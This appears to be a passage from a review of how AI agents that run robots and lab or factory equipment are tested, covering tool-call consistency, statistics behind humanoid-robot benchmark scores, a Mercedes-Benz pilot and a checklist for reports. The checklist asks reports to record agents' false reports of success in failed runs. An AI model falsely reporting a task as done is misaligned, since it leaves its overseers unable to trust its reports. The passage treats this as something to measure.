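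Only consistency in the order of tool calls predicted success. Agents succeeded in 90.2 percent of runs where the order was most consistent, compared with 61.2 percent elsewhere. Consistency in the tools' arguments did not significantly predict success, because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Scoring by exact match to a reference would have counted these differences as errors.

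Arguments may matter as much as tool order when a model runs a machine. The spelling of a name may make no difference in a contact search, but a lost minus sign made a motor speed up on the Siemens test bench. The scoring may also have missed some effects, since it checked only key arguments against expected patterns. For equipment, a fairer comparison would accept small differences in a measured quantity but require the right sign, unit and device.

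Neither this study nor the one from Princeton used physical equipment. In software, an experimenter can restore the exact starting conditions before every run, but in a laboratory, tips wear and powders run low, so two identical command sequences can give different results. Running a fixed program alongside the agent could help separate this physical variation from variation caused by the agent's decisions. If the program's results vary just as much, the agent's decisions are probably not the main cause.

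### Three results from November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of these 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

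Artificial Analysis also gives Astra a score of 71.0, which is ten percentage points higher than its success rate because the score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but successes clustered by task. Astra succeeded in every episode of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode. If all the walking episodes counted as successes, these four tasks supplied 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes in the other six. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. If the episodes were interchangeable despite these differences, Astra's true success rate would be between about 51 and 71 percent. Its lead over Fable would then be unlikely to be luck, while the gap between Fable and Sol easily could be.

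If every task had the same 61 percent success rate, eight successes in a row would occur only 2 percent of the time. Calculated task by task, the figure is at least 40 percent, because four of the ten tasks had perfect scores. The 61 percent rate therefore describes the mix of tasks better than it describes any one of them, and is a poor guide to performance on an eleventh task.

The ten episodes of a task also started from copies of the same notes, so one bad note could spoil all ten. To measure how reliably a model learns a task, the testers would have to repeat the practice sessions as well.

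The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test with more repeats, in which the robotics company XDOF used real two-armed robots on 16 tasks with 30 repeats each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 trials per model, chance can't plausibly explain the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra also managed to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid trials. Those failures alone implied that the earlier models' combined success rate on this task was below about 2 percent, but they didn't show how the next model would perform.

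Earlier in November, Google DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The pilot took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

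The margin of error for the 96 percent figure can't be calculated without the number of trials. The figure could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts, which would be compatible with a true rate as low as 80 percent, or from 960 in 1,000, which would put the rate between about 95 and 97 percent. It also matters whether the figure applies to single brackets or whole containers. If it applied to single brackets and a container held ten, only about two thirds of the containers would be right.

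The pilot also used a different kind of model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces as a vision-language-action model, trained to output movements. It controlled the arms and hands, while a second robot model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training brought a marked improvement and that the drop in performance on the real line was small. The pilot is good evidence that trained robot models can do useful work in a car factory, but it doesn't show that a general language model could do the same job from a prompt and a list of tools.

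### The minimum a report should state

The connection between model and machine can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. A report on an agent that runs equipment should therefore describe the whole setup as well as the score. At a minimum, it should state:

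- the exact model, the date and settings such as temperature
- the tools, the prompt and any software that filters or checks commands
- whether the model acted live or wrote a program beforehand
- whether the hardware was real or simulated
- what counted as one trial and as a success, and who judged it
- the number of runs and successes for each task
- anything the runs shared, such as saved notes or a single setup of the equipment
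- what happened in the failed runs, including damage and false reports of success
- every point at which a person helped

In results published in October 2026, a single agent controlled a simulated factory live, with tracked state and filtered tools. It ran on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B at a temperature of 0.3. The agent fulfilled 84 of 90 orders. It completed 10 out of 10 on each of eight tasks, but only 4 out of 10 when a conveyor falsely reported success.
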